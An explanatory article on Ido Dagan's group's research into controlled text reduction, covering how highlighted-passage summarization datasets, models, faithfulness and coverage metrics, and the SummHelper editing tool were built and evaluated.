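# Ido Dagan's research on controlled text reduction and faithful summarization

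## The task: writing a summary from marked passages

Controlled text reduction (CTR) is a natural language processing task in which a program receives a document with certain passages marked and must write a coherent text that conveys everything in those passages and nothing else. Slobodkin, Roit and colleagues (2022) defined the task and released the first data for it in *Controlled Text Reduction*. Ido Dagan, one of the five authors, is a professor of computer science who founded the Natural Language Processing Lab at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. He is best known for textual entailment, a task that he and two colleagues turned into a public competition in 2005. A text T entails a statement H if, in the standard wording repeated in NIST's *RTE5 Pilot Guidelines*, "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". This is looser than logical entailment, which requires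 H to be true in every circumstance where T is. Researchers now usually call the task natural language inference (NLI), and programs that perform it NLI models.

A good summary states only what its source entails. Current systems often break that rule. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reported an analysis in which about one claim in nine had no support in the cited pages. Readers may not catch such errors even when they know the original. Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, described an experiment in which people watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later read an AI-generated summary of it. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), their memory of the event was 84% accurate after an accurate summary and 45% after a misleading one. Although the experiment used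 video rather than text, it gives reason to doubt that readers will correct a summary's errors. Kohno also found that most of the AI summaries left out the video's central event, so omissions deserve as much attention as unsupported claims.

### Choosing the content and writing it up

Summarizing a document means deciding which parts of it matter, which researchers call *content selection*, and then turning those parts into readable prose. Older summarization programs usually had a separate component for each step; Slobodkin and colleagues cite 2005 work by Regina Barzilay and Kathleen McKeown, who fused sentences from several news reports into new ones. Many later neural systems do both steps in one pass, and developers train them on pairs of documents and finished summaries. Separating the two steps came back into favour from about 2018.

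CTR's nearest precursor belongs to that revival. Deutsch and Roth (2021), in *Incorporating Question Answering-Based Signals into Abstractive Summarization via Salient Span Selection*, built a system that marks important noun phrases in a document and then writes a summary from the marked document. To identify the important phrases in the training examples, they generated a question that each phrase answered and checked whether the question could be answered correctly from the human-written summary. They then trained a classifier to pick such phrases in new documents. Changing the marked phrases changed what the summary covered, but the output often contained information that had not been marked.

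Slobodkin and colleagues objected that earlier researchers, even those who separated selecting content from writing the summary, scored only the finished summary. If that summary leaves out an important fact, researchers cannot tell from the score whether the selecting component missed it or the writing component dropped it. The objection applies less to Deutsch and Roth, who also counted how many of the questions tied to the marked phrases the output answered. When the selection is fixed in advance, the writing component is responsible for every missing or added fact, so researchers can measure and train it alone.

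There is also a practical advantage in that the same trained program can write from many different selections. A student could mark the passages that matter for an essay, or a model specialized in some field could mark them. Members of the group have since worked on selection too. In *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks*, Amar, Shapira and colleagues (2025) treat it as a general task in which a language model receives an instruction and returns the relevant passages.

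### What the definition requires

The input to CTR is a document with a set of marked spans, called *highlights*. The output must be coherent and retain every detail in the highlights. It may add only the "minimum required for coherency", as Slobodkin and colleagues put it, from the rest of the document. They deliberately did not restrict the form of a highlight. It can be a name, a clause, or a phrase in several pieces with unmarked words between them, so the highlights placed end to end may be neither grammatical nor intelligible.

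The definition therefore allows for some context. If a highlight reads "she resigned on Monday", for example, the summary needs her name, which may appear three paragraphs earlier in unmarked text. When the researchers inspected their hand-marked data, they found that 74% of the document-summary pairs needed context from outside the highlights to connect them properly.

The allowance for coherence makes "only" hard to judge. The output may name the woman who resigned, but readers will disagree about whether it may add that she was finance minister, because some will find the title necessary to understand the news and others will consider it an unmarked fact. The definition sets no threshold, so any count of "added" facts depends partly on the reader's sense of what coherence requires.

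### A worked example

The following news item is invented. Bold type shows the highlights.

> **Lowmere council voted** on Tuesday **to close the Mill Street bridge**, which dates from 1931 and carries 4,000 vehicles a day. **Engineers found cracks in two of its supports** in March. **Repairs will cost £2.3 million and take nine months.** **A lorry struck the railings of the Quay Road bridge** last week. The driver escaped unhurt.

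Suppose a program writes: "Lowmere council voted to close the Mill Street bridge, which dates from 1931. Engineers found cracks in two of its supports. Repairs will cost £2.3 million and take nine months, and the government will pay half the bill." This output contains six facts, one more than the highlights.

| Fact | Highlighted | In the document | In the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the Mill Street bridge | yes | yes | yes |
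| Engineers found cracks in two of its supports | yes | yes | yes |
| Repairs will cost £2.3 million | yes | yes | yes |
| Repairs will take nine months | yes | yes | yes |
| A lorry struck the railings of the Quay Road bridge | yes | yes | no |
| The Mill Street bridge dates from 1931 | no | yes | yes |
| The government will pay half the bill | no | no | yes |

Three fractions describe the result:

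- *Highlight faithfulness* is the share of the output's facts that the highlights support: 4/6, or 67%.
- *Coverage* is the share of the highlighted facts that appear in the output: 4/5, or 80%.
- *Source faithfulness* is the share of the output's facts that the whole document supports: 5/6, or 83%.

Including the date of the bridge lowers highlight faithfulness but not source faithfulness, because the date is in the source but not in the highlights. Including the government's contribution lowers both, because the source doesn't support it. In statistical terms, highlight faithfulness is precision and coverage is recall.

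All of these scores depend on how one divides a text into facts. A common unit in research on summaries is the Summary Content Unit, which NIST describes as no bigger than a clause. But a clause can hold several facts. If a judge splits the second row of the table into "the supports have cracks" and "two supports are affected", highlight faithfulness rises to 5/7 and coverage to 5/6, even though the output is the same. In *QA-Noun*, Tseytlin, Roit and colleagues (2025) express each fact as a short question with its answer, and report a division over 130% finer than that of recent methods such as FactScore. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies divided their texts in the same way.

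Counting facts by hand is slow, so researchers often use ROUGE instead, a family of scores that count the words or word sequences two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For CTR, one can use ROUGE to compare the output with the highlights joined together.

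Shared words are a weak guide to truth, however. Another possible output for the same item is: "A lorry struck the railings of the Quay Road bridge. Engineers found cracks in two of its supports." Both sentences are highlights copied word for word, so every word counts as a match under ROUGE-1. Yet the text is false, because "its" now refers to the wrong bridge. An entailment test would catch the error, since nobody who read the news item would conclude that the Quay Road bridge has cracked supports. Slobodkin and colleagues traced a third of the unsupported facts in their models' output to wrongly combined highlights.

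The example also illustrates the context allowance. The words "in a separate accident" are not highlighted, so a strict judge would count them as an addition, but they would keep a reader from connecting the lorry with the cracks.

### Working backwards from human summaries

To test a program on this task, researchers need documents with highlights and, for each, a text that covers the highlights correctly. Slobodkin and colleagues started with summaries that people had already written and asked workers to mark the passages in the document from which each summary must have come. The existing summary then serves as the model answer. Marking passages is much less work than writing prose, so this takes less effort than the more obvious method of marking passages first and paying people to write the texts.

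The documents were 229 news articles from the 2001 and 2002 rounds of the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of summarization benchmarks with expert-written summaries. Most articles had more than one summary, which gave 488 document-summary pairs. An article has roughly 850 words and punctuation marks, and a summary has about 120.

Workers saw the article and the summary side by side and went through the summary one fact at a time. For each fact, they marked the words in the summary that state it, then the smallest set of phrases in the article that fully covers it, meaning that removing any content word would leave some detail of the fact uncovered. To help workers skim, the software bolded article words that shared a dictionary form with words in the current summary sentence. The guidelines warned against relying on shared words, since the right passage is often a paraphrase.

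Other rules dealt with awkward cases. If the best passage said only "the prize" and the summary named the Booker Prize, the worker also had to mark a mention of the name. A passage that used similar words about a different event did not count as a match. If the summary included a detail that was not in the article, the worker left that detail unmarked. The paper describes such cases as rare, but when they occur, the reference summary contains a detail that no highlight supports, so a program that followed the task definition perfectly would produce a different summary.

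The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Fifteen began a training course, and eleven completed it. The course included trial markings, a 20-minute video and written feedback from the researchers. Workers earned $2 for each pair, which took about ten minutes. The whole dataset cost about $1,400.

One worker marked each pair and the authors made spot checks, so the quality of the data depends on how consistently different workers would mark the same text. To measure this, all eleven workers marked the same three pairs. For every summary sentence, the authors then computed intersection-over-union, which is the number of content words that both of two workers marked divided by the number that at least one of them marked. If each marks ten words and they share nine, the score is 9/11, or about 82%. The average was 82.09%, and agreement between the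 workers and two of the authors was 78.23%. Three pairs are a small sample, but the disagreements were mostly harmless. Often the article reported the same event twice and two workers chose different mentions, either of which is correct.

About 40% of the summary sentences match phrases from more than one sentence of the article, so a program cannot do well by trimming sentences one at a time.

### Marking the training data by machine

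A few hundred pairs are enough for testing but far too few for training, so for training the authors used SuperPAL, a program that members of the group had already built to match statements in a summary with statements in its source. Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Summary-Source Proposition-level Alignment* because earlier researchers had matched whole sentences, usually by ROUGE, and had never checked how good the matches were. Whole sentences are too coarse because two sentences may share one fact and differ in three others.

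SuperPAL first extracts propositions from both texts. A proposition here is a verb or similar word together with the phrases that belong to it, such as who did what to whom, even if other words separate them. RoBERTa, a language model, then classifies each pair of propositions as matching or not. Ernst and colleagues took a version of RoBERTa already trained on a large collection of entailment examples and trained it further on 23,492 matching pairs and about 220,000 non-matching ones.

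They obtained the matches with little effort by reusing annotations from earlier summarization contests. Assessors had linked each fact in the human summaries to the same fact in the competing programs' summaries. Many of those programs had copied sentences from the source documents, so the links also connected facts in the human summaries to sentences in the documents.

On a hand-checked test set, SuperPAL reached an F1 score of 52.46, against 29.40 for matching by ROUGE. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. ROUGE wrongly paired a statement about what two Cambodian opposition leaders wanted with one about threats they had cited, because the same names appear in both. SuperPAL matched a summary's mention of successful civil lawsuits against hate groups to a passage about legal victories over the Ku Klux Klan, though the two share hardly any words.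 Even so, SuperPAL found fewer than half of the true matches, and about a third of the matches it proposed were wrong.

Slobodkin and colleagues ran SuperPAL on 1,911 further DUC pairs and on 285,073 pairs from CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news articles with bullet-point summaries. They kept every passage to which the program gave a probability of at least 0.5. To check the automatic highlights, they also ran it on the 488 pairs that workers had marked and compared the two sets of markings word by word. Precision was 66.17, recall 68.35 and F1 65.24, which means that the workers had not marked roughly a third of the words SuperPAL marked, and SuperPAL missed roughly a third of the words they had marked.

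The missed words are probably more harmful. When SuperPAL overlooks a passage, the summary in the training example states a fact that no highlight supports, and a model trained on many such examples learns to add unmarked material. Deutsch and Roth had given the same explanation for the extra information in their own system's summaries, and they deleted from the training summaries any sentence that no marked phrase supported.

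In *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments*, Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2024) applied the method of working backwards beyond CTR, to sets of news articles. Each set covered one topic and had a single professional summary. Five trained workers marked 100 sets and produced 2,256 matches between summary and source, with an agreement of 0.717 on the same intersection-over-union measure. SuperPAL supplied another 1.5 million matches for training.

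The group derived data for six tasks from these matches without further annotation. Together, the matched passages are examples of what a program should select. Passages that match the same summary statement repeat one another, so they can train a program to detect repetition or to find evidence for a given claim. The order of the statements in the summary provides a plan for the text. The remaining two tasks involve writing. One is fusing passages into a single sentence, and the other is CTR with several source documents, which the group elsewhere calls Fusion-in-Context (FiC).

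All of this data is derived from existing summaries, and Ernst and colleagues note that if a reference summary is unfaithful or incomplete, the matches will be worse too. Both datasets consist entirely of news, and Slobodkin and colleagues warn that results may not carry over to texts with a different structure, such as medical documents, legal documents or summaries of meetings.

They also concede that their highlights reflect what a professional summarizer thought important in general, whereas a user might mark any detail of personal interest. The difference could be large. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026), which uses passages that people marked on web pages for their own later use, treats these marks only as a record of what readers chose to keep and does not claim that the passages are objectively important. Every set of highlights in the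 CTR data also comes from a coherent summary, so a coherent text that joins them is known to exist. The data therefore cannot capture cases where a reader of a long article marks unrelated details that may not fit into any coherent text.

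## Training models to keep to the marked passages, and testing them

Slobodkin and colleagues published a first CTR model along with their data in 2022. They started from the Longformer Encoder-Decoder (LED), a neural network for long documents, and trained it on the examples that SuperPAL had marked. They marked the start and end of each highlight with special tokens, a technique from Deutsch and Roth. Most words in LED can draw information only from their neighbours, but the researchers let the marker tokens exchange information with the whole document, and so with one another. They hoped this would help the model join highlights that lie far apart.

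This design doesn't force the model to follow the markers. Deutsch and Roth noted of their own system that a model learns to follow the marked spans only if the spans in its training examples are a good enough guide to the summaries. SuperPAL's markings were a mediocre guide because they missed about a third of the words that should have been marked.

### Why word overlap misleads

To see what the surrounding article contributes, the researchers trained a second LED on only the highlights, joined end to end, and a third on the article without highlights. The researchers also treated the joined highlights as a finished text, with no model involved. Crowd workers rated the fluency of texts for 100 documents on a scale from 1 to 5, and ROUGE-L measured how closely each text matched the wording of the highlights.

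| Text | Fluency | ROUGE-L against the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| LED, article with highlights | 4.58 | 57.87 |
| LED, highlights only | 3.12 | 69.74 |
| Joined highlights, no model | 2.76 | 100 by definition |
| LED, article without highlights | not rated | 36.55 |

The model clearly uses the highlights, because ROUGE-L falls by 21 points without them. The paper's text reports a drop of about 8 points, but its scores show at least 20 on every version of ROUGE. However, ROUGE-L ranks the three texts that the workers rated in the reverse of the workers' order, and gives the least readable one a perfect score.

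A model's ROUGE score can drop when it rewords a highlight to fit into a sentence, which the task requires, or when it adds unmarked material, which the task forbids, and the score doesn't show which happened. Slobodkin and colleagues therefore compared the outputs for ten test documents with their sources by hand, fact by fact. Adding highlights raised highlight faithfulness from 29.94% to 52.48% and coverage from 27.33% to 45.68%. Source faithfulness rose from 80.89% to 85.11%, although in ten short summaries a four-point difference is only a few facts.

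About half of the facts in the model's output came from the highlights. Another third, the difference between the two kinds of faithfulness, were supported by the article but not highlighted. The remaining 15% had no support in the article, and a third of these errors came from joining highlights wrongly. The model's main fault was including material that was not highlighted, and it also left out more than half of the highlighted content.

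### Three remedies

In *Don't Add, don't Miss* (2023), Slobodkin, Avi Caciularu, Eran Hirsch and Dagan tried to fix this by changing the training data, the training method and the way the model generates text. Their main model was Flan-T5, which had already been trained to follow written instructions.

They began with the data, keeping SuperPAL's highlights and discarding the summaries. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote a new text for each set of highlights. If SuperPAL had failed to highlight a passage, the new text could leave it out and the example would still be correct.

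The prompt for GPT-4 contained two worked examples, each of which listed the highlights, merged them sentence by sentence and then gave the final text. On 50 development examples, these intermediate steps raised GPT-4's ROUGE-L from 64.5 to 73.0 and the weaker GPT-3.5's from 47.7 to 68.1. GPT-4 still sometimes skipped a highlight when making the list, and that highlight was then missing from the final text, so the researchers supplied the list themselves. Training a small model on a larger one's output is a form of *distillation*.

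The second remedy was reinforcement learning. In ordinary training, a model imitates examples, including their faults. In reinforcement learning it writes texts of its own, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The score is the *reward*. The researchers used Quark, an algorithm that Ximing Lu and colleagues had introduced in 2022 to rid models of bad habits such as toxic language. Quark repeats three steps:

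1. The model writes outputs for the training documents and adds them to a pool.
2. The algorithm ranks the pool by reward, divides it into groups (eight in this case) and labels every text with a token for its group.
3. The model trains on the labelled pool and so learns what a text from each group looks like. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original model, which protects its fluency.

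Once training is over, the model receives the token of the top group and writes accordingly.

For CTR, the reward was the output's ROUGE-L score against the joined highlights, alternating between recall and precision. Recall is the share of the highlights' words that the output matches, so rewarding it encourages coverage. Precision is the share of the output's words that match the highlights, so rewarding it discourages additions. In development tests, alternating the two gave a ROUGE-L of 70.4, compared with 67.3 for a single reward that combined them.

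The third remedy, look-ahead decoding, works while the model is writing. Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and usually favour the most probable continuation. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, pointed out that the likeliest word can commit the model to a false sentence. In their illustration, the model gave "World" a higher probability than "British", but only "British" led to a summary that the source supported. Their method completes the summary from each candidate token and scores the completed text before choosing. Each candidate receives the score

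> f(yₜ) = log P(y₁…yₜ | x) + w · max h(y₁…yₜ₊ₗ, x)

Here x is the source document and y₁…yₜ is the text so far, ending with the candidate token yₜ. The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that text. The function h rates how faithful the text is to the source after it is extended by l tokens, and the maximum is over all the continuations the program tries. The weight w sets how much this rating counts. In practice, Wan and colleagues always extended the text to the end of the summary, because faithfulness metrics work badly on fragments.

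*Don't Add, don't Miss* replaces h with a ROUGE-L F1 score between the completed text and the joined highlights. In the invented news item about the Lowmere bridges, a model might give the highest probability to a comma after "the Mill Street bridge" and continue with "which dates from 1931". A full stop leads to a version without the date, whose words match the highlights more closely, so look-ahead would favour the full stop.

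The method is slow because the program must write out a whole summary for every candidate token at every step. This may rule it out for commercial systems, according to the paper. Training a second model on the slow method's summaries may get around this. When Wan and colleagues did so, the second model reached similar faithfulness in as little as a sixth of the time.

### How much the remedies helped

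The researchers again checked ten test documents by hand. The highlights contained 195 facts, and each model's ten outputs contained about 180.

| Model | Highlight faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, original training data | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| Flan-T5, GPT-4 data | 79.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 data and reinforcement learning | 81.3% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4 data and look-ahead | 85.6% | 91.3% |
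| GPT-4 data and both methods | 83.4% | 92.3% |

With GPT-4 data and look-ahead, about 154 of the 180 facts in the outputs came from the highlights, and the outputs covered 178 of the 195 highlighted facts. On average, a summary still contained two or three facts that were not highlighted and left out nearly two that were.

The new data made the biggest difference, raising the number of covered facts from about 144 to 177. Look-ahead then removed roughly a dozen additions but covered only one more fact. Reinforcement learning covered four more facts than look-ahead, a gap that a different set of ten documents could easily reverse. Combining the two methods brought no further benefit.

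LED scored 65.8% and 72.9% in the same check, far above its results from the year before. The 2023 paper used a larger version of LED and a different sample of documents, so the increase doesn't measure progress.

The improvement looks larger by the automatic score. ROUGE-L against the highlights was 54.4 for LED and 86.4 for Flan-T5 with GPT-4 data and look-ahead. But this score was also the reward in reinforcement learning and the criterion for look-ahead, and choosing words to raise it can do so without improving the text. Wan and colleagues met a similar problem when they used one metric to choose among finished summaries. The chosen summaries often did well on that metric and worse on the others. The evidence that the 2023 methods work as intended is therefore mainly the manual check, which was small.

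In one of the paper's more surprising results, Flan-T5 trained on GPT-4's texts scored higher than GPT-4 itself on ROUGE-L, 79.9 against 75.1. But GPT-4 led by 80.8 to 75.8 on BERTScore, which compares words by meaning instead of spelling, and crowd workers found its texts more coherent (4.58 against 4.32). The manual check did not include GPT-4, so it is hard to say which model followed the highlights better. Flan-T5 may simply have copied the highlights' wording more closely.

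Scoring against the human-written reference summaries would not have solved the problem. In one test case, the reference included a date that was not in the article and phrased much of the content differently. An output that covered nearly all the highlights scored 43.2 against this reference but 83.3 against the highlights. The researchers also tried entailment models, but found them inadequate on highlights shorter than a sentence.

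### Several sources at once

*Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context* (Slobodkin, Shapira and colleagues, 2024) studies Fusion-in-Context (FiC), the multi-document version of CTR. It uses reviews of hotels and other businesses, where customers often repeat the same remarks and contradict each other. FiC is defined more loosely than CTR. If a highlight praises the sushi, the output may mention "great food". If one guest found the service great and another found the staff unprofessional, "the service was mostly good" covers both.

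Their dataset, FuseReviews, has 1,000 pairs of a highlighted review set and a summary. The pairs cover only 320 distinct sets of eight reviews, because most sets have more than one summary. Trained workers again marked the passages behind existing summaries, but their agreement was lower than for news (61.8% against 82%), mainly because a general statement such as "the rooms were clean" can rest on many different remarks, and workers picked different ones.

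Word overlap is even less suitable here, since a good output may replace three highlights with one general phrase. The researchers built two new metrics. For highlight faithfulness, a large version of Flan-T5 acts as an NLI model and estimates whether all the highlights together entail each sentence of the output, and the scores are averaged over sentences. For coverage, a smaller Flan-T5 takes one highlight at a time and estimates whether the whole output contains it.

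To give the coverage model examples of missing content, the researchers took reference summaries and deleted the sentence that matched a highlight. They also made versions that lacked a different sentence but still covered the highlight, so the model could not succeed merely by detecting that a sentence was gone.

Three of the paper's authors rated 100 outputs for faithfulness and coverage on a scale from 1 to 7. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, was 0.67 between the faithfulness metric and the ratings, and 0.50 for coverage. This means that, ignoring ties, the metric orders two outputs the same way as the raters about 84% of the time for faithfulness and 75% for coverage. The best older metric, BERTScore, had taus of 0.60 and 0.42.

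These correlations are useful but should be treated with some caution. The raters agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.49 and 0.42). The paper's 95% intervals are about 0.01 wide, which is implausibly narrow for 100 outputs. All the outputs came from two models, one of which had no access to the highlights, so a metric that separates these two may still be unreliable for ranking two good models.

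Human ratings of whole texts may also be too forgiving. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. In two of them, the labels matched the average of sentence-by-sentence judgments better than the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. This held for all five language models used to judge the sentences. The other two collections gave mixed results. The FiC faithfulness metric also averages over sentences, so part of its agreement with the raters could arise because both give isolated errors little weight. However, raters have more reason to average in this way on a seven-point scale than when giving a yes-or-no label.

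The researchers used the new metrics to compare five systems, and crowd workers rated coherence from 1 to 5.

| Model | Highlight faithfulness | Coverage | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, reviews with highlights | 72.8 | 86.4 | 4.3 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 54.0 | 82.0 | 4.1 |
| Flan-T5, highlights only | 84.6 | 87.8 | 3.6 |
| Flan-T5, reviews without highlights | 53.7 | 76.9 | 4.1 |
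| GPT-4, prompted with one example | 81.6 | 85.6 | 4.7 |

As in 2022, the model given only the highlights kept to them best but wrote the least coherent text. GPT-4 was much more faithful than the Flan-T5 model given the same input, covered about as much, and wrote the most coherent text.

The two Flan-T5 models given full reviews had surprisingly close coverage scores. The one without highlights scored 76.9, less than ten points below the one with them, whereas LED without highlights scored 27% in the 2022 hand count. Reviews are repetitive, so a generic summary may well cover most of what a worker has marked. The metric may also be lenient. A score in the high seventies on FuseReviews therefore doesn't show that a model used the highlights.

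Reinforcement learning had helped in 2023 but made results worse here. The rewards were the two new metrics, yet faithfulness, as measured by one of them, fell from 72.8 to 54.0, about the level of the model without highlights. Training thus lowered a score it was meant to raise, whereas the usual worry about training on a metric is that the score rises while the text gets worse. The paper doesn't explain the drop and calls for more research on reward functions.

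### Results from newer models

In *SEAM*, Lior, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) tested seven openly available models on FuseReviews, running each ten times with varied instruction wording, examples and review order. They combined the faithfulness and coverage scores into a single F1. Mistral-7B came first with 77.5, just ahead of Llama 3-70B, ten times its size, with 76.8. Gemma-7B came last with 38.5. Some models' scores varied a lot with the prompt. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, averaged 65.7 with a standard deviation of 5.5. Lior and colleagues left out closed models, partly because of the cost. GPT-4's scores in the FiC paper work out to an F1 of 83.6, but with a different prompt and sample.

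On news, Ernst and colleagues found little difference between a model trained for the multi-document task (ROUGE-L 22.42) and GPT-3.5 with one example in its prompt (20.43). Both scores are low because the outputs were compared with the reference summary, not the highlights.

All of these models are several generations old, and there appear to be no published scores for models from 2025 or 2026 on the CTR test set or FuseReviews, so the error rates above are a poor guide to how a current model would handle a highlighted document. The instruction is still in use. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) includes prompts that ask a model to group highlights by sentence and then write each sentence to cover "all and only" the highlighted spans.

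In the closest recent experiment, the model chooses its own highlights. Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, asked Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models to pick 30 important sentences from a long document. In a separate step, they gave the model the document and these sentences and told it to base its summary on the sentences alone. On government reports, this raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's score on SummaC, an entailment-based measure of faithfulness to the source, from 47.97 to 65.73. The same model scored 46.54 when it selected and wrote in a single step, which supports the group's case for keeping the two steps separate.

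Results on other measures were less clear. FactScore, the share of a summary's individual facts that the source supports, rose only from 89.99 to 91.07 for the same model and fell from 90.33 to 89.98 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Du and colleagues also compared the summaries with the whole document rather than the chosen sentences, so a summary full of true but unselected facts would have scored well, even though including such facts was the main fault of the first CTR model.

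## SummHelper: a tool for choosing passages and checking the summary

In the experiments described so far, crowd workers or SuperPAL supplied the highlights. SummHelper, a web application, lets the reader of a document choose them. Slobodkin, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *SUMMHELPER*, objected that most interactive tools start with a complete automatic summary for the user to correct, which is little help to someone who wants content that the summary left out. Their intended users were editors, students condensing notes and lawyers abridging contracts.

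### From article to edited summary

The user uploads one document and marks passages by dragging the mouse across them. Clicking a magic-wand icon shows suggestions in pale yellow. A version of RoBERTa trained on CNN/DailyMail scores every sentence for importance, and the tool suggests the top 30%. The user can accept or reject each suggestion, or mark only part of it. Because the classifier was trained on news summaries, its suggestions suit a general summary, and the developers expect users with particular interests to depart from them.

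A CTR model then writes the summary. It is a Flan-T5 model from *Don't Add, don't Miss*, run without look-ahead to make it faster. Such models still add some unmarked facts and drop some marked ones, so users will probably need to make corrections.

SummHelper shows the summary beside the highlighted document. When the user points at a summary sentence, that sentence and the matching source passages turn bold. Clicking the sentence gives the source passages a blue background that stays while the user looks elsewhere. The user can edit the summary freely, and the tool recalculates the matches whenever typing stops for more than a second.

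### How the tool finds matching passages

SummHelper compares every summary sentence with every source sentence by finding their longest common subsequence, which ROUGE-L also uses. It first reduces words to their lemmas, or dictionary forms, so that "ate" and "eaten" both count as "eat". In the paper's example, the source sentence is "'John has already eaten today', Mr. Smith told his mother" and the summary sentence is "Mr. Smith said 'John ate early today'". Their longest common subsequence of lemmas is "John eat today".

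"Mr. Smith" is not part of this sequence because the summary moves the name to the front. The program therefore deletes the matched words from the summary sentence and searches again, this time finding "Mr. Smith". It makes four such passes for each pair of sentences.

Many of these matches are accidental, so the program discards any with fewer than three content words, meaning words other than common function words such as "the". It keeps a shorter match inside a highlight if the match covers at least a quarter of the highlight's content words. For example, "He then called me" and "He immediately called me" share only one content word, "call", but the program keeps the match because "call" is the only content word in the highlight.

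This method misses paraphrases. Suppose a summary of the invented article about the Lowmere bridges said, "Inspectors discovered damage to the foundations." That sentence shares no content words with the article's "Engineers found cracks in two of its supports", so the tool would emphasize nothing, and the user would have to search the article for the evidence.

As with ROUGE, false statements can match well. If the summary said that the council had voted *not* to close the bridge, the sentence about the vote would still turn bold. A whole summary sentence would also turn bold if its first half matched, even if the model had invented the second half. The bold text shows users where to look, but they still have to judge whether the passage supports the sentence.

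The developers also tried matching by meaning, but found that it was much slower and added little, perhaps because their CTR model stays close to the wording of the highlights. Two of the first six people to test the tool asked for less literal summaries, which would make word matching less reliable.

### The two user studies

In the first study, six people each summarized two news articles, one of about 500 tokens and one of about 800. They played an intern journalist and thought aloud as they worked. Afterwards they filled out the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-statement questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The scores were 95, 95, 90, 67.5, 90 and 82.5, an average of 86.7. Slobodkin and colleagues regard scores above 80 as excellent. The participant who gave 67.5 strongly preferred summaries that reword the source more.

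After each article, the participants also rated parts of the system from 1 to 5. The summaries scored 4.7 for covering the highlights and 4.2 for leaving out unmarked content. The manual check in *Don't Add, don't Miss* had shown the same pattern. The suggested passages received the lowest rating, 3.7, although most participants found them useful for the longer article. That rating may refer to an earlier version of the tool, which always made three suggestions, and participants asked for the number to depend on the length of the text.

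The second study compared SummHelper with a simpler tool, OnlySumm. In OnlySumm, the widely used summarization model BART writes a summary, and the user edits it beside the source. Six new participants summarized one article with each tool, then rated 32 statements on a scale from 1 (preferred OnlySumm) to 5 (preferred SummHelper).

| Aspect | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Control of the summarization process | 4.7 |
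| Usefulness | 4.3 |
| Satisfaction | 4.1 |
| Ease of use | 3.6 |
| Ease of learning | 3.1 |

The 4.7 rating comes from two statements that the researchers added to the standard questionnaire. One was about how easy it was to control what went into the summary, and the other was about making sure that nothing the user wanted was missing. A high rating was to be expected, since SummHelper was built for these tasks and OnlySumm was not.

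The researchers observed that four of the six participants skimmed the article when using OnlySumm and accepted the summary with few changes, even though the instructions for both tools said that "meticulous attention to detail is mandatory". With SummHelper, all six read carefully, and they often marked only part of a suggested sentence. They also took longer, an average of 11.1 minutes, compared with 7.0 with OnlySumm.

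The researchers recruited only twelve people in all, from among their acquaintances, who may have been inclined to judge the tool kindly. Apart from the timings and the researchers' observations, the results are the participants' own opinions. In the second study, OnlySumm lacked both highlighting and the matching feature and used a different summarization model, so any of these differences could explain the preference for SummHelper. Most importantly, nobody checked whether the final summaries were more accurate or more complete. Closer reading should help with both, but the extra four minutes may partly reflect the additional steps rather than closer reading.

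### Letting a model choose the passages

SummHelper's classifier can suggest only what is important in general, so it can't respond to a request such as "find everything about the cost of the repairs". In *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks*, Amar, Shapira and colleagues (2025) proposed a more flexible approach called instruction-guided content selection (IGCS). A language model receives one or more documents and an instruction in plain language, and returns a list of passages copied from the documents. Researchers had previously built separate models and datasets for each kind of selection, but with IGCS only the instruction changes.

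When copying from the source, a model may drop a word, paraphrase or invent a passage. The program therefore searches the source for the sequence of words closest to each passage, counting how many tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. It accepts a difference of up to 15% of the passage's length, but never more than ten tokens, and discards passages with no match that close. A 20-token passage may contain up to three errors. The program keeps the source's wording, so if the model dropped a "not" while copying, the program restores it.

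To test the approach, Amar and colleagues converted six existing datasets to this format and called the collection IGCS-Bench. They also produced training data, GenCS, from sources including medical abstracts, emails, hotel reviews and computer code. GPT-4 wrote five instructions for each set of documents. For a small share of the sets, it wrote instructions that nothing in the text satisfied, so that the data would also train models when to select nothing. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro then each selected passages.

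This gave 12,490 usable examples for about $550. One version of the data contains every word that any of the three models selected, and another contains only the words that at least two selected. In a sample of 105 examples, the models agreed with humans about as well as two human annotators agreed with each other (0.61 and 0.59). Agreement among the models was 0.70.

The table shows word-level F1 scores against the reference selections. The middle column is for Llama-3-8B, a small open model, after training on the more inclusive version of GenCS.

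| What the model must select | Llama-3-8B | With GenCS | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to three sentences on an aspect of a news story | 56.1 | 63.3 | 60.4 |
| Sentences for or against a medical claim | 46.6 | 51.3 | 63.6 |
| Evidence for a debater's argument | 42.4 | 36.6 | 39.5 |
| All sentences on one aspect of a topic | 42.3 | 52.0 | 55.4 |
| The most important passages in several articles | 36.6 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
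| Passages that support a given statement | 27.3 | 33.6 | 50.1 |
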